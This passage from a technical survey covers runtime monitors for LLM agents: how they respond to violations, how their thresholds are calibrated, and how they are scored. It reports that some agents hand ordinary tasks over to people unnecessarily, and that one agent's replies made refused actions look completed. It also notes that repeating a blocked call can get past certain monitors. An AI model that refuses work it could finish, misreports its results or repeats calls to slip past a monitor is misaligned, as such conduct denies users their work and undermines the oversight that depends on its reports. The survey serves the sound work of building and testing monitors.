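Barke and Murali distinguish wrong turns from violations that can't be undone. An agent that relied on stale data or skipped a confirmation can often recover if the monitor blocks its next action and has it fetch the missing evidence. But an agent can't take back an email it has sent or private information it has disclosed. A monitor on outgoing email therefore has to act before the call, whereas the copying monitor can act at any time until people start using the new database.

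A slow monitor can also raise an alarm too late to help. *Cadence* (2026), a preprint on guiding coding agents, describes monitors in which a language model inspects the trace at intervals while the agent keeps working. This avoids delaying the agent, but a serious mistake may become irreversible before the inspection finishes.

### Responses and their costs

| Response | What happens | Main cost |
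|---|---|---|
| Log | Software records the violation and the agent continues | No help for the current run |
| Warn | Software adds a message to the agent's input | The agent may ignore a correct warning or obey a wrong one |
| Block | Software refuses the proposed call | A false alarm stops correct work, and the agent may see no other way forward |
| Pause | Software suspends the work and keeps its state | Delay, during which earlier readings can go out of date |
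| Replan | The agent writes a new plan from where it is | More model calls, and the new plan may be worse |
| Restart | Software restores the starting state and the agent begins again | All progress so far, and part of the budget |
| Ask a person | The work waits for someone's decision | That person's time, and a delay of unknown length |

A system can choose among these responses by the severity of the violation. In *NEXUS* (2026), a preprint on tool-using agents, the system always blocks a plan with several critical violations. If a plan has one critical violation, a risk score determines whether the system blocks it or asks the user to confirm it. For medium violations, the system only sends the plan back for revision. In AgentSpec, whoever writes the rule chooses the response.

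Asking a person can stall an agent's work, even though it looks like the safe choice when the author is unsure. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), as in most such designs, the agent's run stays suspended until that person answers, which could take all night for an overnight job. Agents also hand over work that they could have finished. *Soteria* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, working on retail tasks without a monitor, made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one and transferred 23 tasks to a person. In one of those 23, it made 11 calls to find the customer, the order and the product, and then handed over an ordinary exchange.

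### Checking a call before and after it runs

Blocking a call prevents a violation but can leave the agent stuck, so *Soteria* gives the agent a plan to fall back on. Before the agent calls any tool, a language model writes a plan with steps and branches, and a theorem prover checks it against formal rules. The agent may still depart from the plan, so the monitor described at the start of the report checks every call against the trace.

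Suppose a customer wants to cancel a flight reservation, and the airline's policy requires the agent to first check that the customer hasn't already taken one of the flights.

1. The agent proposes the cancellation without that check. The monitor adds the call to the trace tentatively, finds no earlier check on the same reservation, and blocks the call.
2. The monitor returns the rule that the call would have violated and tells the agent which tool to use first.
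3. The agent runs the check, and the monitor commits the result to the trace.
4. The agent proposes the cancellation again. The rule now holds, so the call goes ahead.

After a tool call, the monitor compares the result with what the tool is supposed to guarantee. If the cancellation tool returns a reservation whose status isn't "cancelled", *Soteria* aborts the run, because the proof about the plan depends on the tool working as described. If the network times out, the agent instead receives the error and may try again.

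Some rules demand a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it. Blocking an action can't enforce these rules, because the agent breaks them by failing to act. *Soteria* therefore checks beforehand that every successful path through the plan includes the follow-up.

The researchers tested the system with four models on 207 tasks in airline service, retail, and work with files and documents. They counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. For every model and benchmark, *Soteria* beat the best of four alternatives by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points, and it recorded no violations. The rules that blocked the calls also scored the runs, which makes the lack of violations less impressive. The researchers also corrected wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

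An ablation on the airline tasks separates the monitor from the planning:

| Version | Success, GPT-5.4-mini | Success, Gemini 3 Flash | Violations (GPT / Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 32% | 13 / 27 |
| Verified plan built from reusable parts | 50% | 38% | 12 / 22 |
| The same with the monitor | 60% | 62% | 0 / 0 |

With Gemini, the agent completed 62% of tasks both with and without the monitor, counting completions that broke the rules. So blocking didn't reduce the number of tasks completed overall, and the gain came from completing more of them within the rules.

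Other results are weaker. When the researchers repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer planning attempts, *Soteria* averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. On Toolathlon, Opus completed 30.2% of tasks without a safeguard, including those where it broke a rule, but 18.6% with *Soteria*. Planning also raised the cost of an airline task with GPT-5.4-mini from about 3 cents to 12.5 cents.

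### Calling an adviser only after an alarm

A monitor can also respond with advice. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) present one such monitor, LivePlan, in the preprint *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*. It helps agents fix bugs in large software projects. The researchers argue that a model asked both to find trouble and to give advice tends to find trouble that isn't there, so LivePlan uses fixed rules to detect trouble and calls an LLM adviser only after a rule has fired.

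The rules check a graph of the agent's actions and thoughts and the sequence of its phases, such as searching for the bug, reproducing it, editing the code and testing the fix. They detect ten kinds of drift. Five, including going in circles and submitting a fix without testing it, lead to a block. The other five lead only to advice, because the behaviour may be justified. For example, seven consecutive steps in one phase count as stagnation, but a difficult bug can require a long search.

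The adviser receives the bug report, the steps since the last intervention, its latest advice and a standard hint for the kind of drift. It recommends only the next step, since a weaker agent may follow a long but mistaken plan to the end. LivePlan waits at least five steps between calls to the adviser and uses the standard hints in the meantime.

The table shows the share of bugs fixed on the Python part of SWE-bench Pro, a set of long programming tasks.

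| Method | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 21.8% | 13.2% | 52.5% |
| Rules with standard hints only | 25.0% | 18.9% | 54.2% |
| Adviser every five steps, no rules | 28.8% | 26.1% | 54.5% |
| LivePlan | 34.1% | 28.4% | 58.0% |

The advisers were stronger models than the agents, so the first row can't show how much the monitor contributed. The third row is a better comparison because it uses the same advisers. Across the three agents, calling the adviser every five steps rescued 99 runs that had failed without intervention and broke 44 that had succeeded. LivePlan rescued 92 and broke 11, so its advantage came from breaking fewer successful runs.

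LivePlan calls the adviser only when the monitor fires, but this still happened at least once in 83 to 94% of runs. It made fewer calls per run, for example 1.5 instead of 7.4 with MiniMax. The rules took a few milliseconds, and the adviser cost between one and six cents per bug.

Chance also affects the results, because an agent may fix a bug in one run and fail in the next. Counting only the bugs that had the same outcome in two runs without intervention reduces LivePlan's gains from 12.3, 15.2 and 5.5 points to 7.2, 9.9 and 3.4. With Gemini, its lead over the regular adviser shrinks to half a point.

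### Repeated alarms and unknown verdicts

An agent may propose the same call again immediately after a monitor blocks it, so whoever writes the monitor has to decide how to handle repeated alarms. LivePlan blocks at most five times in a row, then lets the action through so that the run doesn't stall. This limit is tolerable for a rule about good working habits, but not for one that forbids deleting a backup.

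*AgentLTL* (2026), a preprint on rules for agents' procedures, offers two other policies. A "soft block" becomes a hard stop after a set number of attempts. "Block and warn" never becomes a hard stop, and if the agent's next call is identical to the blocked one, the software treats it as a deliberate override and runs it. This lets an agent with a good reason continue, but an agent stuck in a loop would also repeat the call and get through.

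The verdict "unknown" needs its own response, or the outcome will depend on whatever default the programmer chose. If the software treats "unknown" as satisfied, a failed log server disables the monitor without anyone noticing. If it treats "unknown" as violated, the same failure blocks every refund. For a payment, it makes sense to hold the call, read the signal again a few times, and ask someone if the verdict is still unknown. For a lookup that changes nothing, it is enough to log the verdict and continue.

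### What an intervention gains

LivePlan's counts of rescued and broken runs measure something that a monitor's accuracy leaves out. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, a preprint, work this out for a monitor that restarts the agent after an alarm. Their formula needs four quantities:

- *q* is the probability that the current run succeeds if it continues.
- *p* is the probability that a fresh attempt succeeds with the remaining budget.
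- *τ* is the share of runs heading for failure in which the monitor raises an alarm.
- *φ* is the share of runs heading for success in which it raises one.

The change in the success rate is then

*G* = (1 − *q*)*τp* − *qφ*(1 − *p*)

The first term counts runs that would have failed but succeed after a restart, and the second counts runs that would have succeeded but fail after a restart. The formula assumes that the restart restores the original state, that its outcome is independent of the abandoned run, and that monitoring uses none of the budget.

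If 50 of 100 runs would succeed without a restart, and a monitor correctly classifies 90% of the good runs and 90% of the failing ones, restarting every run it flags restarts 45 failing runs and 5 good ones. If a fresh attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.8, the restarts rescue 36 of the 45 failing runs and lose 1 of the 5 good ones, which raises the success rate by 35 percentage points. If *p* = 0, they rescue none and lose all 5. Restarting breaks even at *p* = 0.1. The monitor is 90% accurate in every case, so accuracy alone isn't enough to decide whether to use it. Even a perfect monitor raises the success rate by at most (1 − *q*)*p*, where *q* is the fraction of runs that would succeed without a restart.

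The formula also shows why it is hard to help a good agent. If 90 of the 100 runs would succeed, the same monitor breaks even only when a fresh attempt succeeds half the time. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) compares runs that start from identical points, with and without interventions. It found the harm concentrated where agents already succeeded often. In one of its counts, interventions rescued 7 runs and broke 11.

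Jain and Vedam's own experiments covered 194 runs on 19 bugs in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The main experiment tested a timer that restarts any run that hasn't fixed the bug after 16 of its 30 model calls. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the timer raised the success rate on seven bugs by 2.29 points, to 85.14%. The whole gain came from one unfinished run on one bug. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, which often needed more than 16 calls, the timer cut the success rate from 68.57% to 26.29%. On 12 further bugs, the timer did not improve Luna's success rate.

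A separate test shows that an intervention can reduce the errors it targets without helping the agent complete its task. After an agent sent three badly formatted tool calls in a row, the software deleted the conversation but kept the edited files. The share of runs ending in a format error fell from 90% to zero, but none of the 20 treated runs fixed its bug, compared with one of 20 untreated runs. The average cost rose by 56.7%.

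Finally, the researchers checked whether they had enough data to choose between restarting and continuing for a given bug and moment. Their procedure abstains when the plausible ranges for the two success rates overlap, and it did so in all 103 comparisons. This isn't surprising with five runs per bug and model. They warn that continuing after an abstention doesn't mean that continuing is the better choice.

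The argument against relying on accuracy depends on the formula, which holds under its assumptions regardless of the SymPy results. The experiments tested a timer and a reset, but no trained monitor. Measuring the effect of any response other than a clean restart requires running the same tasks with and without that response, as Liu and colleagues did.

### When enforcement refuses correct work

The false alarms in Jain and Vedam's work come from misjudging how a run will end. A rule-based gate can be just as harmful when it applies a correct rule to an inaccurate record of what has happened. In their preprint *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) measured this in simulated purchasing projects.

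In each project, a user gives the agent a plan whose steps depend on one another, and then asks for steps out of order over 44 turns. The user also cancels a step, mentions finished steps again, and orders one step redone. A run succeeds only if the agent carries out every step it should, exactly once each time, and nothing else. The researchers compared four conditions, with 128 runs of each in the main tests of the two Qwen models:

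- **Transcript:** the agent has only the conversation.
- **Checklist:** it also sees an accurate list of each step's status.
- **Directive:** software keeps its own record of the project and tells the agent each turn what follows from it, such as "already done".
- **Enforcement:** the agent gets the same directives, and the software refuses any action that conflicts with the record.

A language model builds the software's record from the user's description, and a step counts as done only when there is a receipt for it. On ten-step projects, Qwen3-235B's success rates, in the order of the list, were 38%, 55%, 84% and 98% without step-by-step reasoning, and 80%, 80%, 88% and 95% with it. With reasoning, the last two rates no longer differed significantly.

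The researchers then corrupted the record by flipping "done" marks and deleting dependencies. Success under enforcement fell from 98% to 72% with an average of 0.8 errors per run, to 41% with 1.9, and to 6% with 6.5. One false "done" mark is enough to make a run fail, because the gate then blocks a step that the user still needs.

Such errors also occurred without sabotage, though rarely. Across ten sets of enforcement runs with Qwen3-235B, the agent failed to complete a requested step 68 times, and in 35 of those cases the record had wrongly marked the step as blocked.

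Replacing refusals with directives doesn't solve the problem. In another test, a model reworded the user's requests, and the software still matched about 97.6% of them to the right step. The success rate fell from 100% to 78% under enforcement and from 92% to 58% with directives. It did not fall significantly with the transcript or the checklist. An agent told that an unfinished step is "already done" will usually skip it.

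The timing of a refusal message also affects whether the agent reports its work accurately. With a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, the agent's replies made 70 of 86 refused actions look completed, because the agent learned of each refusal only on the next turn. When the software reported refusals in the same turn, none of 89 refused actions looked completed. Zhang and colleagues also recommend that a gate show its interpretation of which step the user means, and ask when that is unclear.

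Two outside benchmarks suggest where enforcement is worthwhile. On airline tasks, a gate compiled from the airline's policy raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%, but it made no difference to the smaller model, which rarely broke the policy. PM-Bench tests whether an agent can recognise from ordinary text when to do something it was asked to do earlier. A gate that enforced another model call's judgement refused about 22 of the smaller model's choices per run, of which 17 were correct. Success was 55% with this gate, 63% with the transcript alone, and 72% when the agent was shown the record without enforcement. Refusal thus suits conditions that software can check against reliable records, and is risky where a model has to interpret text.

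### A response for the overnight copy

The copying monitor reads its signals from the databases, so its record is fairly reliable, and its first response is cheap to repeat.

| Verdict for a table | Who acts | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Monitoring software | Log the result and release the success report for the table |
| Violated, first alarm | Monitoring software and agent | Pause the table, copy the changed rows again and repeat the check |
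| Violated, second alarm | Owner of the table | Keep the table paused while the owner decides how to proceed |
| Unknown | Monitoring software | Query the database three more times over ten minutes, then ask the owner |
| Not applicable | Monitoring software | Release the report only if the source table is empty too |

To pause a table, the software holds back the success report for that table while the agent continues with the others. Employees can still edit the source. The new copy of a row has to replace the old one, since adding it alongside would create a duplicate customer. The software also has to record the new reading time.

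The safety margin from the previous section can make one correction set off two alarms. If the monitor counts edits from the five minutes before each reading, and the agent copies a row again three minutes after a colleague's correction, that correction will set off a second alarm. The agent should therefore wait until the margin has passed before copying the row again.

A false first alarm wastes a few minutes but does no damage, because recopying an unchanged row leaves the new database as it was. In Jain and Vedam's terms, the response almost never ruins a good run, so many more false alarms are acceptable than with a monitor that restarts the whole copy. Waking the owner is disruptive, so that happens only after a second alarm. The agent will have recopied the changed rows within minutes of the first alarm, so another edit suggests that something is writing to the table repeatedly.

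The message to the owner should list the changed rows, the times of the edits and, if the database records it, the account that made them. It should also let the owner choose between stopping all edits while the table is copied once more and postponing the move of that table. If the owner hasn't answered by the start of the working day, the software reports the table as incomplete and the company keeps using the old database.

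## Calibrated monitors and their error rates

Calibrating a monitor means setting its threshold from data and choosing error rates that fit the consequences of the response to an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal runs in which the monitor raises an alarm, and the miss rate is the share of failures for which it raises none. Moving the threshold usually lowers one rate and raises the other. Which mistake is worse depends on what an alarm triggers, as Jain and Vedam's formula for restarts showed.

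A confidence score from a language model is not enough to calibrate a monitor. Suppose an LLM judge rates the risk of each run from 0 to 100, and the monitor raises an alarm above 80. A score of 80 doesn't mean that 80% of such runs go wrong, and it doesn't show how many normal nights at this company would score higher. The limit is explicit, as a parameterised monitor requires, but someone chose it because it is a round number.

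The scores can be useful even if they are wrong as probabilities. If failing runs tend to score higher than normal ones, the author can have the judge score a few hundred past runs, count how many normal ones exceed each possible limit, and use those counts to choose a limit.

### Rare failures and repeated checks

Most runs of a working agent are normal, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs contain a violation and the monitor detects 90% of them, which gives 18 true alarms. False alarms will outnumber these if the monitor flags more than about 1.8% of the other 980 runs.

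| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 1% | 18 | about 10 | 65% |

The false alarms come from the 980 normal runs. Raising the detection rate to 100% while keeping the false-alarm rate at 5% would add only two true alarms, and 29% of alarms would be true. When failures are rare, reducing false alarms helps the person who answers the alarms much more than raising the detection rate does.

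In general, let π be the share of runs with a violation, *d* the detection rate and *a* the false-alarm rate. Then

share of alarms that are true = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*a*)

Test collections often contain a far higher share of failures than ordinary work, so alarms look more reliable in testing than they will be in use. If 500 of the 1,000 runs contained a violation, the monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise 450 true alarms and 25 false ones, so about 95% of its alarms would be true.

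False alarms also accumulate across checks. If 20 independent checks each raise an alarm in 1% of normal runs, about 18% of normal runs (1 − 0.99²⁰) will produce at least one alarm. This total is lower if the checks tend to react to the same events, and it can never exceed 20 × 1% = 20%. Limiting each check to 0.05% keeps the total to at most 1%, however the checks overlap.

Repeating a check during a run raises the chance of at least one false alarm. A monitor with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each of 50 steps would interrupt about 40% of normal runs. The monitor's author therefore has to set the threshold based on the false-alarm rate per run rather than per step.

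### Setting the threshold from normal runs

Conformal calibration is a simple way to do this:

1. Collect *n* normal runs that played no part in building the monitor.
2. For each run, record the highest score that the monitor gave at any step.
3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate *a*, and sort the *n* scores from lowest to highest.
4. Use the *k*-th smallest score as the threshold, where *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *a*)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
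5. In new runs, raise an alarm when a score exceeds the threshold.

With *n* = 200 normal runs and a limit of *a* = 5%, (*n* + 1)(1 − *a*) is 201 × 0.95 = 190.95, so the threshold is the 191st smallest score. If no two scores are equal, nine of the 200 runs lie above it.

This works because, if the next normal run is of the same kind as the 200 old ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places when ranked with theirs. It exceeds the 191st old score only if it takes one of the top ten places, which has a probability of 10/201, or 4.98%. In general, the probability is at most (*n* + 1 − *k*)/(*n* + 1), which is never more than *a*. This holds regardless of how the scores are distributed or how good the model that produced them is.

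Calibrating a monitor to a false-alarm limit of 5% requires at least 19 normal runs. With exactly 19, the threshold is the highest score among them. With 18, the formula sets the threshold at the 19th smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the monitor can never raise an alarm. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 runs. If 20 checks split that 1% equally, each has a limit of 0.05% and requires at least 1,999 runs. Calibrating the 20 checks together, by counting the normal runs in which any of them raises an alarm, therefore usually takes fewer runs.

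The 5% is an average over all the sets of 200 runs that the author might have collected. The threshold from any one set may be too low or too high. If the runs are independent, the false-alarm rate varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, so a true rate of 6% would not be unusual.

The method also does not limit how many failures a monitor misses. A monitor that gave every run a random score would satisfy the guarantee but detect only about 5% of failures.

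### When new runs differ from old ones

The ranking argument requires *exchangeability*, meaning that shuffling the old and new normal runs would not change the sequence's probability. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable. Overnight copies may stop being exchangeable if the company replaces the agent's model or adds another job that edits customer records.

A change of season can have the same effect. Suppose the company collects its 200 nights in summer, and normal nights in December look like the busiest tenth of those summer nights. Nine of the 20 nights in that tenth lie above the threshold, so the monitor would raise a false alarm on nearly half of December's normal nights instead of the planned 5%.

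Changing the monitor after looking at the calibration runs also violates the condition. An author who adjusts a word list until the 200 nights produce few alarms has fitted the monitor to those nights and needs new runs to set the threshold.

A measured false-alarm rate can miss its target even without such problems. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on early warning of agent failures, uses the conformal rule with a 10% limit on false alarms. All 18 of its trained monitors exceeded that limit on τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service conversations, with average false-alarm rates of 11 to 13%. The calibration and test runs came from the same collection, so a changed environment is an unlikely cause. With 718 successful runs in each group, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about 1.6 percentage points. All 18 monitors used the same split of the runs, so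 one unlucky split may explain why they all exceeded the limit.

### One threshold against more complex methods

The workshop paper *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a single calibrated threshold is good enough. Its experiments covered written solutions to mathematics problems and conversations with harmful content, not agents with tools. The decision is similar, though, because the monitor receives a score after each step and has to choose when to stop. For the mathematics problems, a second model estimated after each step whether the solution was still correct, and the monitor raised an alarm when the estimate fell below the threshold.

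They set the threshold in two ways. The first requires (false alarms + 1)/(*n* + 1) to stay within the limit on the calibration data. With 200 runs and a limit of 5%, this allows nine false alarms and gives the same threshold as the conformal rule above. The second requires the true false-alarm rate to stay within the limit for a chosen share of possible calibration sets, such as 90%. By a standard binomial calculation, that would allow only five false alarms among the 200 runs. This stricter threshold gives more assurance that the false-alarm rate is within the limit, but the monitor misses more failures.

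The researchers compared the single thresholds with two versions of e-valuator, a method that fits a separate statistical model for each step and adds up the evidence as the steps arrive. The single thresholds stayed within their false-alarm limits. One version of e-valuator exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on solutions by Mistral 7B, the weaker of the two models that wrote solutions. Neither approach was consistently better at detection. A version of e-valuator detected more of the harmful conversations in one collection, and the single thresholds detected more in the other.

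On mathematics problems, the single thresholds flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average, much sooner than e-valuator did. Each method's average covers only the wrong solutions it detected. Schirmer and colleagues report that e-valuator detected more wrong solutions, and the additional ones may have been harder to notice early.

Changing the signal made a larger difference. When the researchers replaced the second model's estimates with the writing model's confidence in the words it had produced, detection at a false-alarm limit of 30% fell from over 90% to about 50%, and changing the threshold can't add information missing from the score.

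### Learning readable rules from past runs

People can't easily inspect a neural network's score, so *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Amazon, learns a monitor made of readable rules. A language model first proposes predicates about observable events, such as tool errors, repeated actions and edits. The researchers then expand these with counts, time windows and negations into a pool of 5,356 predicates. One might be "at least three tool errors in the last ten steps". A rule joins up to eight predicates with "and", and the monitor joins up to eight rules with "or". The monitor therefore fires at a step if every predicate in at least one rule is true.

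A search program looks for rules that fire at a small share of steps in successful runs and a large share in failing ones. It makes small changes to the rules and keeps the set with the widest gap between these two shares. In the experiment, the search could disregard 10% of the successful runs and 60% of the failing ones, so the researchers accepted from the start that the monitor would miss many failures.

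Because a successful run may also contain errors and repetitions, a single firing doesn't stop the agent. The monitor keeps an evidence value that starts at 1, and multiplies it after each step by

e^λ / (1 − *p* + *p*e^λ) if the rules fire, and 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*e^λ) if they don't

Here *p* is a reference share of firing steps, and λ controls how strongly each step counts. In the experiment, *p* was 0.78 and λ was about 0.328, which gives factors of about 1.065 and 0.768. The monitor stops the run when the evidence reaches 100.

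The evidence behaves like a gambler's money. If the rules fire with a probability of at most 78% at each step of a successful run, whatever happened before, the evidence doesn't grow on average. A gambler who starts with 1 and makes only fair or unfavorable bets has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. With these factors, the monitor responds only to persistent trouble, because it needs at least 73 firing steps to stop a run and each step without a firing cancels about four firing steps.

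The preprint proves an upper bound on the probability of stopping a run that would have succeeded. The proof assumes exchangeability among the successful runs and among the failing ones. It also assumes stability, which means that replacing some training runs, or leaving one out, barely changes how the learned rules behave. Under these assumptions, the method needs no separate calibration runs.

However, the limit is loose when there is little data. The experiment had only 34 successful training runs, so even with perfect stability, the preprint's simplified formula gives a limit of about 34% at 90% confidence, before adding the error from the betting step.

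Chen and colleagues ran a coding agent based on a small model, Ministral 3 8B, on the 300 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Lite. They learned the rules from 180 runs and tested them on the other 120. The chosen monitor has seven rules about repeated failed actions, tool errors, editing and testing.

| | Training runs | Test runs |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs stopped | 46 of 146 | 29 of 98 |
| Successful runs stopped | 1 of 34 | 3 of 22 |
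| Tokens saved | 38.80% | 34.46% |

The false-alarm rate rose from 2.94% in training to 13.64% in the test. The test had only 22 successful runs, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 35%.

The monitor stopped three runs that would have succeeded, so the number of bugs fixed fell from 22 to 19. The preprint emphasises the success rate among completed runs, which rose from 18.33% to 21.59%. The agent also used about 24% fewer tokens per fixed bug, but this is worthwhile only if the savings matter more than the three lost fixes.

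The monitor stopped 32 runs, of which 29 (91%) were failing. That percentage depends heavily on the agent's failure rate, which was 82% of tasks. For an agent that fails in 2% of runs, a monitor with the same detection and false-alarm rates would be right in only about 4% of its alarms.

### Early warning at a fixed false-alarm rate

PrefixGuard has a language model read samples of an agent's logs once and write a parser that sorts each step into fields such as tool, arguments, result and status. A small neural network, trained on past runs with known outcomes, then calculates a risk score after every step, so the monitor needs no LLM calls while the agent works.

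Huang and colleagues trained some networks to recognise the last four steps of failing runs, and others to predict at any step whether the run would eventually fail. The table gives results from the revised preprint, with thresholds set for a false-alarm rate of 10%, though the measured rates were 7 to 12%. "Detected" means the alarm came before the last step. "Time left" is the average share of a failing run remaining when the alarm came, with missed failures counted as zero.

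| Benchmark | Last four steps: detected | Last four steps: time left | Eventual failure: detected | Eventual failure: time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (web browsing) | 51.4% | 3.5% | 65.7% | 40.1% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 99.7% | 16.5% | 87.8% | 55.3% |
| SkillsBench (coding) | 74.1% | 5.9% | 69.6% | 56.0% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 96.4% | 22.4% | 87.9% | 62.3% |

On WebArena, the first kind of network ranked individual steps by risk well, with an average precision (a measure of ranking quality) of 0.836, compared with 0.298 for random scores. But it detected only about half of the failures, and almost at the end of the run. A likely reason is that a successful run has to stay below the threshold at every step, so a single suspicious step causes a false alarm even if the agent recovers. A threshold high enough to avoid these false alarms leaves many failures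 undetected until the run is nearly over.

A monitor can also have a high detection rate but raise its alarms late. In the same tests, a much simpler statistical method detected every failure on the other three benchmarks, but with only 4 to 8% of the run left on average.

Training the network to predict eventual failure made its alarms come much earlier. But the training data included other runs of every test task. TerminalBench has 34,397 runs of only 89 tasks. The network may therefore raise an early alarm because it recognises a task that agents usually fail, not because it has detected a mistake in the current run. In that case, restarting the same agent would help little, though a stronger agent might succeed.

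The first version of the preprint also tested two LLM judges, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On WebArena the better judge had an average precision of 0.450, compared with 0.900 for the best trained network. The judges received no past runs with known outcomes, so the gap may be due largely to the training data.

### Comparing a monitor with random stopping

Withholding answers, even at random, reduces the number of wrong answers people receive. The preprint *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) separates this effect from a monitor's ability to recognise bad runs. Its monitor withheld an answer after the second tool error, or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned.

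With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the monitor withheld 33.5% of answers on 600 tasks. The share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%, a drop of 23 points. Withholding the same number at random would have cut the share to 55.8% × (1 − 0.335), or 37.1%, so only about 4 of the 23 points came from telling good runs from bad.

The rule about tool errors was the useful part of the monitor. It withheld 139 answers, and the agent got 85% of those tasks wrong in a comparison run without the monitor. The rule about numbers withheld 62 answers, but the agent got only 24% of those tasks wrong in the comparison run, below the 56% expected by chance. This was partly because the rule mistook list numbering and parts of dates for unsupported numbers.

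With another agent, Qwen2.5-7B, the drop was slightly larger, at 24 points. But the monitor did worse than random withholding, leaving wrong answers on 31.3% of tasks when random withholding would have left them on 24.7%. Without the random baseline, this monitor would have looked better than the first.

Even the 4 points are doubtful, because the scoring counted an answer as correct if it shared certain words with a reference text that only described the task. In the revised preprint, Gurram rescored 475 of the GPT-4o-mini tasks with software that works out the correct tool results. The monitor had withheld answers on 186 of those tasks. The comparison run got 100 of those 186 wrong, whereas withholding the same number at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers. Results vary between runs of the same agent, so this doesn't prove that the monitor was worse than chance, but Gurram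 withdrew the earlier claim that it helped. The agents in these tests are old models.

Stopping 32 of Chen and colleagues' 120 test runs at random would stop about 26 failing runs and 6 successful ones on average. The learned rules stopped 29 and 3. A random choice would stop three or fewer successful runs about one time in ten, so the experiment is weak evidence that the rules can tell failing runs from successful ones. PrefixGuard does much better in this comparison with chance. Random alarms with a false-alarm rate of 10% would detect about 10% of failures, while its monitors detected at least half.

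### A threshold for the overnight copy

The copying monitor's score for a night is the largest `changed_share` of any customer table. Suppose the company replays the monitor on logs from 200 nights, and an administrator confirms that the new database was correct after each night. The score is zero on 180 nights. On the other 20, the monitor counted only harmless edits within the safety margin.

Suppose also that the 191st smallest score is 0.0002. Conformal calibration with a 5% limit would set `max_changed_share` to this value, and the monitor could then miss the single corrected address it is supposed to catch. The company should keep `max_changed_share` at zero and use the 200 nights to measure how many false alarms that causes.

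The monitor raised false first alarms on 20 of 200 nights, a rate of 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 15%. If a colleague edits a copied row on one night in 50 and the monitor always detects it, the monitor will raise 20 true first alarms and 98 false ones in 1,000 nights. The company can accept that many false alarms because a first alarm only makes the agent copy a few rows again.

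The second alarm, which wakes the table's owner, needs a much lower false-alarm rate. Suppose the changed rows are copied again after the margin has passed, and the replay gives a second alarm on 2 of the 200 nights. The rate is 1%, with an interval of about 0.1 to 3.6%, which means anything from one unnecessary call every two years or so to about one a month. If that range is too wide, the company can send second alarms as messages to read in the morning until it has data from more nights.

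The record should state the limit, both false-alarm rates, and the dates of the nights used to calculate them. The company should measure the rates again whenever it changes the safety margin, the agent's schedule or the other jobs that write to the customer tables. It can also watch for unreported changes by counting first alarms. It should see about five in 50 normal nights, and 15 would suggest that something has changed.

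None of the 200 nights contains a failure, so the company can't use them to measure the miss rate. It needs nights with real edits to copied rows, or test copies in which someone makes such edits on purpose.

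## Scoring and testing a monitor before it is used

People can score a monitor on the four properties before it runs and use the scores to see which part still needs work. They need separate tests to determine whether the check means the same as the original sentence.

### A rubric for the four properties

| Property | Question | Fail | Partial pass | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observable | Can software read every signal that the condition needs, in time for the response? | An essential signal doesn't exist, or the agent's own word is the only source | The signals exist but miss some cases or arrive late | Trusted sources supply every signal in time |
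| Parameterised | Can someone change the objects, period and limits without rewriting the check? | The description leaves them out | Some have explicit values, and others are blank or hidden in code | Each has a named value with a unit |
| Actionable | Does every verdict lead to a response that a known party can carry out? | An alarm has no definite response | A first alarm has one, but repeated alarms or "unknown" verdicts don't | Every verdict has a response, a responsible party and a deadline |
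| Calibrated | Does the author know how often the monitor is wrong? | Nobody has measured either error rate | Someone has measured one rate, or has used runs unlike those ahead | Both rates come from suitable runs and fit the cost of the response |

The four criteria depend on one another, although *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, recommends that a rubric's criteria be independent. A monitor with no signal has no scores from which to set a threshold, so if it fails on "observable" it also fails on "calibrated". Its error rates apply only to particular settings, and a wider safety margin changes them. Which error rates are acceptable also depends on the response. It therefore makes sense to score calibration last, and to score it again after any change to the other three.

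Averaging a monitor's scores can hide a failure that prevents it from running. Suppose each of four criteria is scored 0 for a fail, 1 for a partial pass and 2 for a pass. A monitor that relies on edit times in a database that doesn't store them could score 0, 2, 2 and 0, while one that partially passes every criterion scores 1, 1, 1 and 1. Both average 1, but the first can't run at all, while the second may already be useful.

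*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a preprint that rates whole robot systems, avoids the problem by capping the overall level at the level of the weakest safety-critical dimension. *Studying Detection Rule Generation as a Unified Task* (2026) instead uses a fixed order of priority. An LLM judge compares two security rules first by faithfulness to the request, then by technical correctness, and last by whether they contain unsupported additions. For monitors, it is probably best to show all four scores and look at the lowest first. A partial pass on calibration may be acceptable if a false alarm does no harm.

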